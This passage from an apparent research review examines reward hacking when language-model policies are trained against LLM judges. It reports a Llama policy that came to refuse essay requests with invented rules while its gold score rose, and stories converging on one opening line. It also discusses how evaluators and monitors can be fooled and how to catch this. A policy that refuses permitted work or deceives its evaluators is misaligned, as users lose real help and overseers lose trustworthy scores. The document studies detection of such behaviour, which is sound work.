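A policy's gold score can rise while its answers become useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 6 from both the gold evaluator and a human reader, while a deceptive refusal scores 9 from the evaluator and 0 from the reader. If a share s of the responses are deceptive, the average scores are

gold = 6 + 3s

reader = 6 − 6s

At s = 0.1, the gold score is 6.3 and the reader's score is 5.4. At s = 0.5 they are 7.5 and 3, and at s = 1 they are 9 and 0. For each point the gold score rises, real quality drops two points, so quality falls fastest where the gold curve is steepest.

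Something similar probably happened to the Llama policy. It started as an instruction-tuned model that could write an essay, and by step 1,100 it was refusing to. To a human reader, its quality must have peaked earlier, at a step nobody measured. The finding that reasoning judges prevented the decline therefore holds only for gpt-oss-120b's scores.

A developer would be better off with the answer-only failure, because the gold score shows when to stop training. In the reasoning run, the gold score would have led the developer to continue long after the policy stopped being useful. Human readers could find the true peak by comparing outputs from the slow climb before step 700 with later ones.

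### A second judge for the stories

Raychev and colleagues checked their gold evaluator's ranking with a different judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B. They did this in two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy, one with 4B judges and one with 14B judges. In each setting, they took the best snapshot from the answer-only run and the best from the reasoning run, and the new judge compared the two snapshots' stories for 40 random prompts. The last column gives the win rate implied by the gold evaluator's Elo ratings.

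| Judges used in training | Answer-only wins | 95% interval | Implied by gold ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 | 28.5–57.8% | 69% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 | 47.0–75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 | 41.7–63.1% | 75% |

The overall result is inconclusive, because ruling out an even split would have taken at least 49 wins out of 80. But the gold ratings predict about 60 wins, so the second judge's preference for the answer-only stories was much weaker than the gold evaluator's, if it had one at all.

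One explanation is that the gold evaluator's preference was peculiar to it. Another is that the second judge was a noisy judge of fiction. If people prefer the answer-only story in a share h of pairs, and a judge agrees with them at rate a, with errors unrelated to which policy wrote the story, the judge will prefer the answer-only story in a share

a h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

The gold ratings imply h = 0.75. For a, we use 0.62, the rate at which Claude 4 Sonnet matched professional screenwriters in a separate test on stories. With these values, the judge would prefer the answer-only story 56% of the time, or in about 45 of 80 comparisons. That is close to the observed 42, so the check neither confirms nor refutes the gold ranking.

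Like the gold evaluator, the second judge is a Qwen3 model and gave its verdicts without reasoning. A judge from another company would have been a more independent check.

### Stories that open with the same line

Repetitive writing can also get a high gold rating, as in the 4B answer-only run, where 94% of the best snapshot's stories share an opening line. Duplicate lines were more common in that run than in the matching reasoning run, though style converged under both kinds of judge. Raychev and colleagues therefore caution that the answer-only advantage doesn't extend to diversity.

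An evaluator that scores one prompt at a time can't penalize repetition across stories, and neither can a human rater who reads only one pair. But 94% of this policy's stories share an opening, so two chosen at random would both have it 88% of the time (0.94²). Showing raters several outputs from one policy would reveal the repetition, and a program that counts repeated lines could find it with very little compute.

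### Does the winning judge share the evaluator's format?

In each 2026 study, the winning judges have the same format as the gold evaluator. Reasoning judges won in Liu and colleagues' study, where the evaluator reasons before scoring, and answer-only judges won in the creative-writing study, where it answers directly. If judges with the same format make similar mistakes, a policy that exploits its judge's mistakes would keep a high gold score whenever that judge and the gold evaluator share a format. The choice of evaluator could then explain why the two studies rank the judge formats in opposite order.

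Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from when they evaluate unfamiliar outputs. If the gold evaluator and the answer-only judges share such preferences, part of the answer-only advantage would reflect that similarity rather than better writing.

Sharing a format with the gold evaluator isn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone had the same format, yet the gold scores of the policies trained against them collapsed. The judge that imitated brief reasoning failed too.

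A narrower hypothesis fits both studies better: the winning judges had learned to imitate everything the gold evaluator writes. An answer-only evaluator writes only a verdict, so a judge fine-tuned on its verdicts learns to imitate its entire output. gpt-oss-120b also writes out its reasoning, which only the distilled judges learned to imitate. Reasoning judges trained with GRPO on verdicts alone imitated neither evaluator and did poorly in the first study and usually worse in the second. However, this hypothesis came from looking at these results, so they can't also be used to test it.

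The check with Qwen3-235B-A22B is weak evidence against a pure format effect. That judge matched the gold evaluator in format and model family but did not clearly prefer the answer-only stories, as it should have if those similarities were enough to produce the preference.

The easiest test, which needs no new policies, is to have a reasoning evaluator trained on the same Reddit votes compare the saved stories again. If the answer-only policies won, for example, 67% of comparisons under the original evaluator but only 45% under the reasoning one, their average win rate would be 56%. That would put their general advantage at 6 percentage points above 50%, with the evaluator's format shifting the result by 11 points in either direction. If they won about 67% under both, the format hypothesis would be wrong for these policies.

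Raychev and colleagues propose comparing their gold evaluator with the Qwen3-32B model they trained it from. Both would judge the same pairs of human stories, early policy stories and late policy stories. If the two agreed more on the late stories, that would support the idea that the evaluator reverts to its original preferences, but it wouldn't show which stories people prefer.

A full test would require training two gold evaluators from one base model on the same human preferences, one to reason and one to answer directly. Each would label data for both kinds of judge, and both evaluators and a human panel would rate all the resulting policies. An older experiment by Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning evaluator with both kinds of judge on general instructions. It can't settle the question because the judges were off-the-shelf models and the results are available only as a plot, without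 a confirmed table of the numbers.

### What human raters preferred

Two teams at Alibaba had people compare policies trained with a reasoning judge and with a scalar reward model. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the larger comparison in *Rewarding Creativity*, using a 72-billion-parameter policy trained to continue stories. They first trained their reasoning judge to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning on about 1,400 pairs for which Gemini's verdict matched the choice of professional screenwriters, then trained it with GRPO on a larger set of preferences. Annotators compared stories for 300 prompts held out from the policy's training.

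| Comparison | Reasoning judge's policy preferred | No preference | Scalar model's policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, against standard GRPO with the scalar model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Li and colleagues, with only the judge changed | 62.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Jia and colleagues | 16.9% | 72.3% | 10.8% |

The second row is the most informative, because both policies used the same optimizer and the same method of weighting rewards. But the scalar reward model agreed with screenwriters on only 54.1% of 500 test pairs, barely better than guessing, while the reasoning judge agreed on 68.3%. The result therefore shows that training with a fairly accurate reasoning judge produces a better policy than training with a nearly random scalar model, but not how the judge would compare with a competent scalar model.

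In the study by Jia and colleagues, the scalar model judged fixed pairs more accurately than the reasoning judge did. Human raters preferred the reasoning judge's policy to the scalar model's, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The human evaluation could detect larger differences, since raters preferred the reasoning judge's policy to its starting model in 47 cases and the starting model in 13.

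Both teams collected human ratings only for finished policies, so the ratings can't show when quality peaked or whether it then declined. Li and colleagues don't say who the annotators were. Human preferences don't support or contradict the rankings in the two 2026 studies, because neither comparison included an answer-only judge.

### Which evaluators would catch these failures?

Human readers are the best protection against the deceptive refusals, because someone who asked for an essay and got an invented rule would know that the request had failed. But readers would need to make about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a true preference of 55% from an even split, and more if many end in ties. The creative-writing study has roughly 750 snapshots, too many for people to rate each one with that precision. They could instead rate the starting policy, the snapshot with the highest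 gold score and the final one, which would be enough to reveal a gold curve that rises while quality falls.

People also disagree about fiction, and Li and colleagues cite low agreement between annotators as a known problem. Their test suggests that off-the-shelf language models are a poor substitute for human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the screenwriters on 60% of pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet on 62%.

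Answer checks mark a refusal wrong, however persuasive it is, because it contains no correct answer. They don't apply to essays or stories, but a developer could mix some math problems into the prompts used to monitor a run on open-ended tasks. If the policy began refusing everything, its accuracy on those problems would drop even as its gold score rose. The math problems wouldn't catch a policy that refuses only writing requests.

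A held-out judge from another model family is practical to run on every snapshot, and it can catch mistakes peculiar to the gold evaluator's family. GPT-4.1's failure shows that using a different model, prompt and scoring scheme isn't always enough. The held-out judge should come from a different developer than the gold evaluator and have no role in training, since the policy would otherwise learn to exploit it too.

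Using several evaluators helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. If a deceptive output fools each of three judges 30% of the time, independently, it fools a majority 21.6% of the time and all three 2.7% of the time. If the judges share the same weakness, both figures rise to 30%. Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles of judges and prompts, but their attempts to fix the prompt failed, which suggests that rewording it for one model adds little protection.

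A panel of language models can agree with people when a policy isn't deceptive. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model, using four language models and a small panel of non-experts as judges. The models' majority vote favored the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the starting model in 13.3%. The human majority favored the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%. People declared more ties, but when there was a winner, the trained policy won 83% of the time with the models and 85% with people.

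That agreement doesn't show how the four models would have rated a policy trained to deceive them. The most useful outputs to send to human readers are those on which the evaluators disagree. A random sample of the rest is also useful, because a deception that fools every evaluator produces no disagreement.
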